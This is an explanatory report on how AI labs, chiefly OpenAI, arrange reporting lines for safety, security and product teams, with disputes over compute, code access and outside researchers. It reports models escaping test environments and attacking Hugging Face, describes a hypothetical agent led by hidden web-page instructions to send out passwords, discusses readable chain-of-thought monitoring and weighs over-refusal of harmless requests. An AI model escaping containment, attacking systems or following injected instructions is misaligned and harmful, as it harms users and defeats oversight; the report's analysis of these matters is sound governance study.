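# Reporting lines of safety, security and product teams in AI labs: one chain of command or several

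## What are reporting lines, and what do the three teams do?

A reporting line is the chain of managers above a team, who set its goals, pay, staffing and budget. In AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, the safety team tests and restrains the models, the security team guards the company's systems and secrets, and the product team turns the models into services and sells them. Safety and security staff often ask product staff to wait, or to spend money and computing power on work that brings in no revenue. When they cannot agree, someone higher up has to decide, and the reporting lines determine who.

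Labs have arranged their reporting lines in several ways. Those who favour a shared manager expect the teams to start working together earlier and to quarrel less. But a shared manager may leave each team's beliefs, budgets and incentives unchanged, so that the same quarrel continues one level lower in the organisation. Labs seldom publish their organisation charts, so outsiders have little information, most of it from job advertisements, press reports of internal memos and the labs' own safety policies.

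### The daily work

A safety team tests models for dangerous or unwanted behaviour and builds measures against it. An undated job advertisement, OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, describes one version of the work. Staff collect incidents in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision) did harm, and turn them into training material and repeatable tests. For example, if an agent deleted a customer's files without asking, a researcher might recreate the situation as a test, run each new model through it and report how often the behaviour recurs.

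Other safety staff work on rarer and worse outcomes. The role described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* involves measuring extreme risks, designing red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a model to find its weak points) and working in the Preparedness team. That team sets targets for safeguards under the company's written policy on severe risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but the company replied that it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

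A security team protects the lab's systems, model weights, data and secrets from theft, intrusion and leaks. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them effectively has the model. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* lists checkpoint encryption as one of the projects. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and the engineer encrypts it so that an intruder or disloyal employee who takes the file cannot use it.

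A product team turns models into services, and its managers judge it by launches, use and revenue. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Self-Serve Business Growth Lead* is responsible for targets for how many businesses adopt the company's tools, keep using them and pay for more. One task would be to redesign how a single programmer's trial of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, leads to a paid subscription for the whole office. Product managers also run launches with outside partners, as in OpenAI's *Product Manager, ChatGPT and Codex App Ecosystem* role.

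The models come from a fourth group, the research organisation. An engineer in OpenAI's *Training Performance Engineer* role studies large training runs, finds where the processors sit idle and removes the delay. OpenAI measures that team's success by how fast models train and how fast ideas become experiments and products. Staff in the *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Post-Training* role then prepare trained models for release. OpenAI also wants a research engineer on Codex to help decide which capabilities and fixes are ready for major model runs. If a safety tester finds a problem that can only be fixed by retraining, another team has to accept the fix into its run.

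These advertisements all come from OpenAI and show what it wants applicants to think of the work. Still, they differ much more in their measures of success than in the values they profess. The post-training advertisement includes keeping models safe among the team's duties, and *Product Design Manager, Growth*, for a team whose purpose is to gain users, contains the line "Safety is more important to us than unfettered growth." Teams can share that value and still differ in doctrine, which is a team's shared beliefs about what its job is, which dangers matter and how work should be done. A growth designer and a red-teamer may both sincerely put safety first but disagree about whether a particular flaw is a danger or a nuisance.

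### What a reporting line controls

The manager above a team sets its quarterly goals, approves new positions, writes the reviews that decide pay and promotion, and divides the budget. In an AI lab the budget includes time on specialised computer chips, which training runs and large safety tests require. A public promise of computing power does not guarantee a team a share of that budget. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had then secured to a safety research team, but half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it received far less, through an ordinary allocation that the company reassessed every quarter.

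The reporting line also governs escalation, which means taking an unresolved dispute to a higher manager, a committee or the board. An employee normally escalates through her own manager, who can settle the matter, pass it on or do nothing.

A decision right is the formal power to make a given choice, such as approving a launch, and its holder need not manage the team doing the work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Officer whose duties include approving relevant training and deployment decisions, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A launch can therefore depend on someone who has no say over the product team's pay. The same evaluation found that this arrangement was rare, with the median developer scoring 0 per cent for having an executive risk officer. The scores are based on developers' published safety policies,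 so a lab that has such an officer but does not mention one in its policy would also score 0.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its text appears online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers that sign it commit to describing in writing how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk, which is roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. They must confirm the framework containing this description at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, and complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market.

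Many employees have more than one manager. Organization charts show the full manager with a solid line and the secondary manager with a dotted one. According to *Solid Line Reporting*, a guide by the consultancy Global Integration, the full manager handles objectives and appraisal, and the employee tends to defer to that manager in a dispute, while the secondary manager has a claim on part of the employee's time. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, advises companies to let both managers contribute to the appraisal but leave formal evaluation and career development to the full manager. PMI's *The Matrix Organization* notes that the meaning of both kinds of line depends on local custom, so a dotted line from a safety team to a board could mean a monthly meeting or much less contact.

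Who someone works with each day is separate from either kind of reporting line. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the head of preparedness post OpenAI advertised in December 2025 sat inside its Safety Systems organisation but involved work across research, policy and product. Embedded staff are specialists who work every day inside another team, whether or not they report to its manager. OpenAI has also sought researchers to spot risky behaviour as it first emerges in early training, which would be hard to do without working closely with the people who run the training.

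Integration goes further than embedding by placing a checking team inside the organisation whose work it checks. Independence means that the people a team checks don't control its pay, budget, careers or access to senior decision-makers. Both come in degrees. For example, a safety team might have a protected budget but no way to reach the board, or the reverse.

### Five charts and one launch

A hypothetical lab plans to release a coding agent in ten days. A tester finds that when the agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions, it copies the customer's passwords to an outside address in 3 out of 100 trials. The flaw involves both the model's behaviour and data protection, so either the safety team or the security team might have found it. The tester wants to delay the launch until the researchers have retrained the model, which takes three weeks. The product manager wants to launch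 on schedule with a filter that blocks suspicious traffic, which takes his engineers five days to build. The lead researcher does not want to interrupt the next training run for either of them.

The lowest common manager is the most junior person with authority over both sides of a dispute. In the table below, a step is one handover from a person to their manager, and the first step is always from the tester to her head of team. The tester works in the safety team, except in the third chart, where she works in security. In the fourth chart, the shared executive has no authority over the research organisation.

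| Chart | Lowest common manager of tester and product | What that manager answers for | Steps | If research must give way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. All teams meet only at the chief executive | Chief executive | The whole company, including revenue, funding, reputation and legal duties | 2 | Chief executive, 2 steps |
| 2. Safety under research | Chief executive | The whole company | 3 | Head of research, 2 steps |
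| 3a. Security under product | Head of product | Launches, use and revenue | 2 | Chief executive, 3 steps |
| 3b. Security under operations | Chief executive | The whole company | 3 | Chief executive, 3 steps |
| 4. Safety, security and product under one executive | That executive | Whatever mix of revenue and incidents the chief executive sets | 2 | Chief executive, 3 steps |
| 5. Checking team reports to the board | Board of directors | Duties to the owners or to a founding mission | 2 | Board, 2 steps |

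Suppose each manager needs two days to check the finding before deciding or passing it up. After two managers have checked it, six days remain and the engineers can still build the filter. After a third check, only four days remain, and the lab must either launch late or launch with the flaw.

Under the first chart, the matter reaches the chief executive with time to spare. She is responsible for the whole company, so she can weigh stolen passwords against a missed deadline, but she also has other disputes in the company to settle that week.

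In the second chart, the head of research settles safety's argument with research instead of the chief executive, but the argument with product has to go up one more step. OpenAI adopted a form of this chart in July 2026, when its safety teams began reporting to a vice-president of research and safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). In the invented lab, the head of research can order the retraining herself after two steps. She has no authority over the launch date, so that part of the dispute has to go to the chief executive, and it arrives too late for the filter. It also depends on her to pass it on. She is responsible for how capable the models are and how quickly they train, and she may think 3 in 100 is too small a number to raise with the chief executive.

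If security reports to product, the finding reaches a decision-maker quickly, while the filter is still possible, but that person is also responsible for the launch. Having security report to operations avoids this conflict but adds the third step. The operations chief mainly answers for cost and for keeping services running, and has no stake in this launch date, but may not have much interest in the flaw either.

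The fourth chart seems to allow the fastest response. One executive can, in a single meeting, delay the launch, move engineers to the filter and tell the security team to watch for stolen passwords. Her decisions will depend heavily on her own goals. If the chief executive rewards her mainly for revenue and gives little weight to incidents, she is in nearly the same position as the head of product in the third chart. She also cannot order the retraining, because the researchers report to someone else.

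A reporting line from a safety team to the board resembles the one that internal auditors have in many companies. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes the arrangement. The first line is the managers who run the work, and the second is the risk staff who support and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which assesses the other two and reports shortcomings to the governing body, usually the board. Most big technology companies had an internal audit team at that time, though it often neglected the wider social risks of AI, and medium-sized research labs usually had none. Auditors mostly examine whether other people's checks work, so they would be unlikely to find the password flaw themselves. The fifth chart therefore helps in the example only if the testers belong to the team that reports to the board or can give that team their results. The two steps in the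 table may also make this chart look faster than it is. A board that meets once a quarter will not decide anything in two days unless it has authorized a committee or its chair to act between meetings.

The five charts have nearly the same number of steps, but they end with very different people, who have very different reasons to care. A decision right can change the outcome under any of the charts. If the lab's rules require a risk officer to sign off on every launch, the tester needs to convince that officer, and the head of product cannot use seniority to release the agent without the officer's signature.

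### Rivalry and useful disagreement

The lab wants some of the conflict in the example. It employs a tester to object and a product manager to press for release, and if they never disagreed, one of them would probably be doing the job badly. Rivalry, by contrast, is competition between teams for resources, priority or authority. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave an example in remarks quoted by Gizmodo. After the company's image generator went viral in March 2025, he said, OpenAI took "a bunch of compute from research" to serve users, which he described as sacrificing the future for the present. Teams can compete in this way even when nobody is hostile or wrong about the facts.

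In practice, the two kinds of conflict occur together. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would settle the disagreement. If the tester and the product manager disagree about whether the filter works, another thousand trials should settle it. If they disagree about who gets the engineers for the week, more engineers would settle it. Neither more trials nor more engineers would help much if the product manager's bonus depends on launching this quarter. The tester and the product manager may also agree on every number but disagree about whether 3 in 100 is a serious flaw, which is a difference of doctrine.

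Moving both teams under one executive immediately changes who decides. The division of engineers and the bonus terms change only if the executive also rewrites the budget and the goals. The move doesn't affect whether the filter works, though it may affect how soon anyone tests it. Its effect on doctrine is much harder to predict, since people tend to keep their idea of the job when they change managers. It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of a conflict a reorganisation changes than whether it ends the conflict.

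## Why do the three teams come into conflict?

The best-documented disputes between these teams all took place at OpenAI. One was about computing power for safety research, another was about protecting internal code, and the most recent was about contact with outside researchers. They may reflect OpenAI's history as much as anything common to AI labs, and reporters seem to have heard about them mostly from people on the losing side.

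### Product and safety

The simplest conflict is over a launch date, as in the example of the coding agent. The New York Times described one such dispute in September 2026, in an article that also ran as DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing their capabilities. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further precautions.

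Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The emails suggest that executives weighed a request for caution against a release date and chose the date, though the emails don't prove that closer monitoring would have prevented the attack. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, told the newspaper that the company took all such concerns seriously, but he acknowledged that it needed to improve its security practices faster.

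Refusals cause friction every day, not only before a launch, because users are annoyed when a model refuses a harmless request. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its filter stops 90 of the dangerous requests but also blocks 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. The safety team proposes a stricter setting that would stop 99 dangerous requests but block 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 20,000. The change would stop nine more dangerous requests a day and block about 15,000 more harmless ones.

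A product manager can see customers leaving on a chart, but the safety team can't show anyone a harm that didn't happen. Economists have modelled how workers shift their effort towards whichever task their employer can measure. Even with better measurement, the two teams would still not know how much harm one dangerous request could cause. Nine recipes for nerve gas could do far more harm than nine recipes for a stink bomb.

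Safety research also needs the same chips that train new models and serve customers. OpenAI made its best-known attempt to set some aside in July 2023, when it announced a new team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, were to lead it. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

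That wording allows several readings, and Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited one person familiar with the team who said that its members never learned which one applied. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units of computing a year, the team might expect 20 units every year, 5 units every year, or 1 or 2 units in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in its first year and still kept its promise. The promise also covered only the chips secured by that date, so if the company's total computing power grew fivefold, 20 units would be 4 per cent of the new total.

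It is also unclear which teams were supposed to receive the computing power. OpenAI called the new team its main research bet but said it expected many teams to contribute, so the company could argue that work elsewhere counted towards the 20 per cent.

The people who told Fortune about the shortfall said the allocation never came close to 20 per cent, so their claim does not depend on a fine point of wording. Researchers at OpenAI could also request "flex" computing, which gave them extra chips for new projects between quarterly budget meetings. According to Kahn's sources, leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.

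The sources disagreed about when the shortage of computing power began. Five backed Leike's complaint that his team had been struggling to get enough, and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, as a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, Sutskever stopped coming to work, and the team lost the one person with enough standing to get it computing power. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days. If that source is right, the falling-out between Sutskever and Altman was not the only cause.

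Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other teams. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the computing power. The sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or their shares, but they agreed about the shortfall.

Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike publicly and said that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They also favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on much more powerful future ones. So the company's leaders may have given the team few chips partly because they doubted the value of its research. If so, more chips would have helped the team less than one might expect.

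Fortune (2024) reported that Murati, a senior executive, frequently had to settle disputes between the company's safety researchers and its commercial team. New disputes still arose, and in those over computing power, she and her colleagues reportedly decided against the safety researchers.

None of this shows how OpenAI divides its chips now. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 the company paused some of its training of advanced models and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped from a test environment. The figure of 20 per cent came up again that week, when OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about that much to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. But that figure covers only the monitoring of models at work, so outsiders cannot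 use it to work out how much computing power safety researchers receive for their own experiments.

### Product and security

Security staff want fewer people to be able to see and change things. Product staff usually want wider access, because they work faster when they can read another team's code, copy a solution or fix a fault themselves. Researchers want this too, so both groups often oppose the security team.

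In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Indian Express, that OpenAI employees had been warning about security for years. Five people familiar with the matter said the warnings began before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Employees took the warnings to top executives and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

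One worry was the company's "monorepo", a single store that held most of its code. Anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The store was so large and tangled that an intruder might once have struggled to find anything useful. An AI agent can now search it quickly, so the same access has become more dangerous.

Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments, or sandboxes, where researchers test new models. Researchers often altered the tools to suit their work, and the company did not always check the altered versions for weaknesses. People take this kind of shortcut when a review would delay them by a day and they have never seen the harm it is meant to prevent.

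OpenAI disputed parts of this account. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate stores with strict controls, and that the monorepo contains neither all of its code nor the model weights. It also said it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has a strong approach to security under Dane Stuckey, who became chief information security officer in October 2024. A spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, called OpenAI one of the most targeted organisations in the world and said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working.

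Much of that reply describes the company's current practice, while many of the warnings concern earlier years, so both accounts could be largely accurate. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on anonymous employees. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and through them reached internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

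An insider may not need to break into a company's systems to misuse them. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has yet decided the case. If the allegation is true, a tool that helps honest staff find documents quickly also helped him find ones he had no reason to read.

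Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, blamed competition, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while their rivals are so close. That pressure affects the executives above the teams as well as the teams. Employees told the New York Times that two senior people, Brockman and Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, as DT Next also reported. By November a product executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had taken charge of securing the internal systems. One person told Reuters that Sottiaux had reassigned a quarter of the production engineers to this work in August.

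### Safety and security

People who fear powerful AI often want labs to guard it closely, so one might expect safety and security staff to be natural allies. In 2023, for example, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, wrote an internal memo warning that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He gave the memo to some board members after an outsider had hacked into the company's internal messaging system, Slack.

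OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he disputed the charge and said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He has also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the security memo. He had argued for tighter security against spies while talking to outside experts about safety research, and evidently saw no contradiction. Many safety researchers would agree with him because they see outside review as a way to catch mistakes, but a security officer has to treat every outside conversation as a possible leak.

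The same disagreement led to three more dismissals in autumn 2026, this time over a technical secret. Many current models work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff can read it, or have another model read it, to notice when an agent is planning something it shouldn't. Some newer designs let a model do more of its reasoning internally, which may make it more capable but leaves less to read. A lab that gave up such a design alone would risk falling behind its rivals, so people who want to keep the chain of thought readable favor an agreement among the labs. Negotiating one requires discussing model designs with people outside the company, and those designs are among the secrets security teams guard most closely.

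Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang all worked on these questions at OpenAI. The fullest account of what happened to them is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times also published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. In the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid the less readable designs. Balesni shared it within OpenAI, and by August he and some colleagues had written a similar one. He says he discussed theirs with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

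Korbak came into contact with outsiders through the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out a limited investigation, and Korbak joined the team working with it. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside the company, he argued that METR was getting too little access. According to OpenAI, Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

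On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that a new OpenAI model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation, in which security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The officers found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October.

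OpenAI gave its reasons for the dismissals on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. It said the three employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described publicly. It denied punishing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it agreed with the three about keeping models open to monitoring. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved Signal for such use, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

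The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had allegedly mishandled. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he heard only that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety above its near-term interests, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

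Wang's case is odder. She says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to that inbox for recruiting. She says she asked it to remove the access nearly a year earlier, that it failed to do so, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

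Both sides accept that the Signal chats with an outside researcher took place. They disagree about whether the three researchers gave away anything secret, whether the rules were clear when they acted, and whether their views on safety played any part. Greenblatt denies having given confidential information to The Information. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without revealing more secrets, or its evidence may be weak, and outsiders can't tell which. The researchers have a fair point about the clarity of the rules, at least for the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter to the board and the company's safety committees, they called the investigation unprecedented and said that staff were still working out internal policies during it.

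Security officers ran the investigation, but Korbak says he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, and the company's research leaders signed the public explanation. The conflict was therefore not simply between the security and safety teams. The researchers also wrote in their letter that Balesni had checked with his own reporting line throughout. If so, his managers knew about his outside work, and this still did not protect him. The argument over outside access continued in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and the three researchers objected to the limits on them, as Zvi described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

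Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. The fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for every dismissal, because the remaining staff don't know what the three who were dismissed did wrong and can't be sure of avoiding it.

### Interviews at other companies

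Well before these events, researchers found similar complaints among people who do "responsible AI" work. They look for unfairness and other harms in a company's AI products. Their work resembles that of a lab's safety team, though it deals less with catastrophic risks.

In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Bogdana Rakova and colleagues (2021) asked 26 practitioners from 19 organisations on four continents how responsible AI work was organised and how they would like it to be. Many described companies that acted on a problem only after pressure from the press or regulators, where nobody clearly owned the work and the usual performance measures gave little credit for it. They wanted the work to have clear owners and to begin early in a product's development.

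For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These employees struggled to get attention in companies that organised work around launches, and to express their results in the numbers managers rewarded. They often had to rely on personal persuasion, and they took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

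They also complained about frequent reorganisations, which separated them from colleagues who knew how a product worked and had learned to trust them. Moving several teams under a shared manager is also a reorganisation, so at first it may damage some of the cooperation it is meant to encourage.

Both studies use small samples, drawn mostly from one side of the argument. A product manager might have described the same meetings as a series of late and vague objections. But the interviewees worked for many companies, so the conflicts over launches and incentives are unlikely to come only from the personalities at OpenAI.

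### Resources, incentives and doctrine

Most of these disputes have several causes. In the table, "resources" means things that one team can have only if another goes without, and "incentives" means what people gain or lose by their choices. Some entries are inferences, because the people involved have not always explained their motives.

| Dispute | Resources | Incentives | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
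| Computing power for Superalignment | Chips that other teams also wanted | Leaders gain more from new models than from long-term research | Whether to study future systems or test present ones |
| Monitoring of models during tests | Staff time to set it up | A release date to meet | How likely a model is to do harm during a test |
| Wide access to code | Engineers to separate and guard it | Pressure to keep up with rivals | Whether open sharing or restriction should be normal |
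| Contact with outside researchers | Very little | Commercial value of secret designs | Whether outsiders make a lab safer or less secure |

A shared manager could most plausibly change the division of resources. If she controls the budget, she can move engineers or chips within days without persuading anyone that the other team was right. But she must control the disputed resources and want to move them. An executive in charge of safety, security and product could not have given the Superalignment team chips that belonged to the research organisation. The leaders who refused the team's requests seem to have had the authority to grant them.

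Incentives are harder to change, though a shared manager has some influence over them. She could make part of a product manager's bonus depend on how many serious flaws turn up after a launch, or reward a safety team for finishing its tests early enough to be useful. This would probably reduce quarrels over release dates and refusals, but she can't remove the competition with other labs.

The teams' beliefs about how to do their work would probably change least. A security officer may distrust outside reviewers while a researcher distrusts secrecy, and a manager might bring them closer together over several years by hiring differently or having people work in each other's teams.

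Much sooner, she could write down what staff may tell outside researchers and by what means. Korbak has asked for such rules. The researcher and the security officer would still disagree about where the limits should be, but the researcher would know them before sending a message.

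## What did OpenAI change, and what followed?

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a manager who also runs part of its research. Security staff stayed in a separate chain of command, which by November seems to have also included the people who build and sell products. As far as outsiders can tell, the two chains meet only at Sam Altman, the chief executive.

OpenAI's experience is therefore only a partial test of what a shared manager can do. It is also hard to interpret, because the company's models attacked Hugging Face within days of the change, many executives left that summer, and most of what the public knows about the reporting lines comes from memos that reporters saw.

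### The teams of 2023 and their closure

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had at least three safety groups. Safety Systems worked on models that customers were using or would soon use. Preparedness, under Aleksander Madry, assessed catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and models that act more independently, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). Superalignment, which had been promised a share of OpenAI's computing power, worked on much more powerful future systems.

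Dividing the work this way gave each kind of danger its own specialists, but the teams were small and each had to request staff and chips separately. When the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger left in May 2024, she wrote that technology companies can weaken people who try to hold them accountable by sowing division among them. Fortune (2024) interpreted this as suggesting that OpenAI was doing so to its own ethics, safety and governance teams. If she was right, combining the safety teams might have given them more influence over budgets. OpenAI instead closed several of them, one at a time.

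OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024. A few months later, Madry left Preparedness for a job on AI reasoning. When Miles Brundage resigned that October, OpenAI closed the team he led, AGI Readiness, which had advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people. By April 2025, a later head of Preparedness had also moved to other work, and OpenAI had put a committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, in charge of safety governance.

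OpenAI next closed its Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team promoted OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. It had seven employees, against about 25 in Superalignment. They moved to other teams, and their leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team the successor to Superalignment, which suggests a second retreat from the same research, but Platformer's account suggests the team had a different role. OpenAI probably lost less technical research in this closure than in the first, but it lost another group whose job was to ask whether the company was keeping to its purpose.

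### Spring 2026: two functions, two executives

In April 2026, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, went on medical leave, and Brad Lightcap moved from chief operating officer to special projects, reporting directly to Altman, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

That spring Altman also reportedly handed safety to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the company's president. This claim is somewhat uncertain because it has circulated mainly in second-hand accounts of a report by The Information, but it fits later events. Chen announced the July changes to the safety teams. According to DT Next, the employees who described Brockman's part in daily security decisions to the New York Times also said that Altman was not closely involved in security. Neither fact proves that a handover took place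 in the spring, or that Altman had paid closer attention before.

If the report is right, Altman separated two functions that often depend on each other. Suppose a safety researcher thinks a test environment is too easy to escape from, and the engineers who could tighten it work for security. She can ask them directly, and they may well agree. If they refuse because they are busy, her request has to go up to Chen and across to Brockman, and only Altman can overrule either of them. Altman was already the lowest-ranking manager the two teams shared, but he now had a deputy between him and each team and less reason to follow the details.

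### The July merger

Wired reported the next change on Friday 10 July, just after the release of the model GPT-5.6. Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, a vice-president and the head of alignment. Her title became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams before, became his interim replacement under Glaese, as Gizmodo also reported. Glaese reports to Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary by aidatumpoint.

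The first reason Chen gave was that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had become much shorter. He also wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions", as quoted by The Next Web.

Shorter release cycles make late testing harder. For example, if a lab's final safety tests took three weeks and retraining a model to fix a serious flaw took another three, a lab that released a model every 24 weeks could find and fix a flaw with 18 weeks left in the cycle. At one release every six weeks, testing and retraining would take up the whole cycle. The obvious remedy is to test models while they are still in training, but safety staff would then need access to the training runs, which the researchers control.

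OpenAI could have given the safety staff much of that access by embedding them in research teams while they kept their own management. A shared manager can do more, because Glaese can tell researchers under her to interrupt their work when a safety test finds a problem. The same authority lets her tell the safety staff that a problem is not serious enough to justify an interruption. Critics of the change worried about this, and The Next Web reported their view that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product.

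Glaese was already working on a safety problem before she took over the safety teams, because alignment research tries to make models do what people intend. That makes her a less surprising choice than her research title suggests. She probably shares more of those teams' views than a manager of large training runs would. But she reports to Chen, who is responsible for how good the models are and how soon they are ready, and his goals will shape hers.

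The merger brought safety staff closer to the researchers, but it also seems to have added a manager between safety staff and the chief executive, the one person who can overrule the product managers. An objection to a launch would now go from a tester to Jain, then to Glaese, Chen and finally Altman. In the invented case of the coding agent, it would reach Altman with four days left, too late for the engineers to build their filter. Real disputes can move faster, since people send messages and call meetings.

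Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024, and left at the end of July 2026. Chen thanked him in the memo. Heidecke may have objected to the merger or may have already been planning to leave. The order of events fits either explanation.

According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of the latest move from those of a longer shift in the same direction. OpenAI was also still combining the teams well after the announcement. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in the middle of "a messy reorganization".

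### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risk and cyberattacks, according to the report. The company described the change as streamlining before its planned IPO, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

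The next day a spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement, and that all of them reported to Jain. Constantin (2026) added this reply above her original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, and pointed out that the two accounts describe nearly the same arrangement. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

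The two sides mostly agree on who does what, but disagree about whether the result is still a team. Whether it is called a team matters less than whether anyone below Jain is responsible for all the severe risks together, because some risks span more than one specialty. For example, a model might be unable to design a dangerous virus but able to hack into the computers of a laboratory that stores the design of one. The biology specialist could pass the model and the cyber specialist could see an ordinary hacking problem, even if both did their jobs properly. Someone has to combine their findings, and by OpenAI's account that person is Jain, who also runs the rest of safety systems.

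The company had appointed a head of preparedness earlier in 2026, and that person was still there in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. In August, the spokesperson mentioned three subject leaders and Jain, but no head of preparedness. This makes the newspaper's version somewhat more plausible, though a short reply to a reporter may not mention every leader. The spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", without the word "interim".

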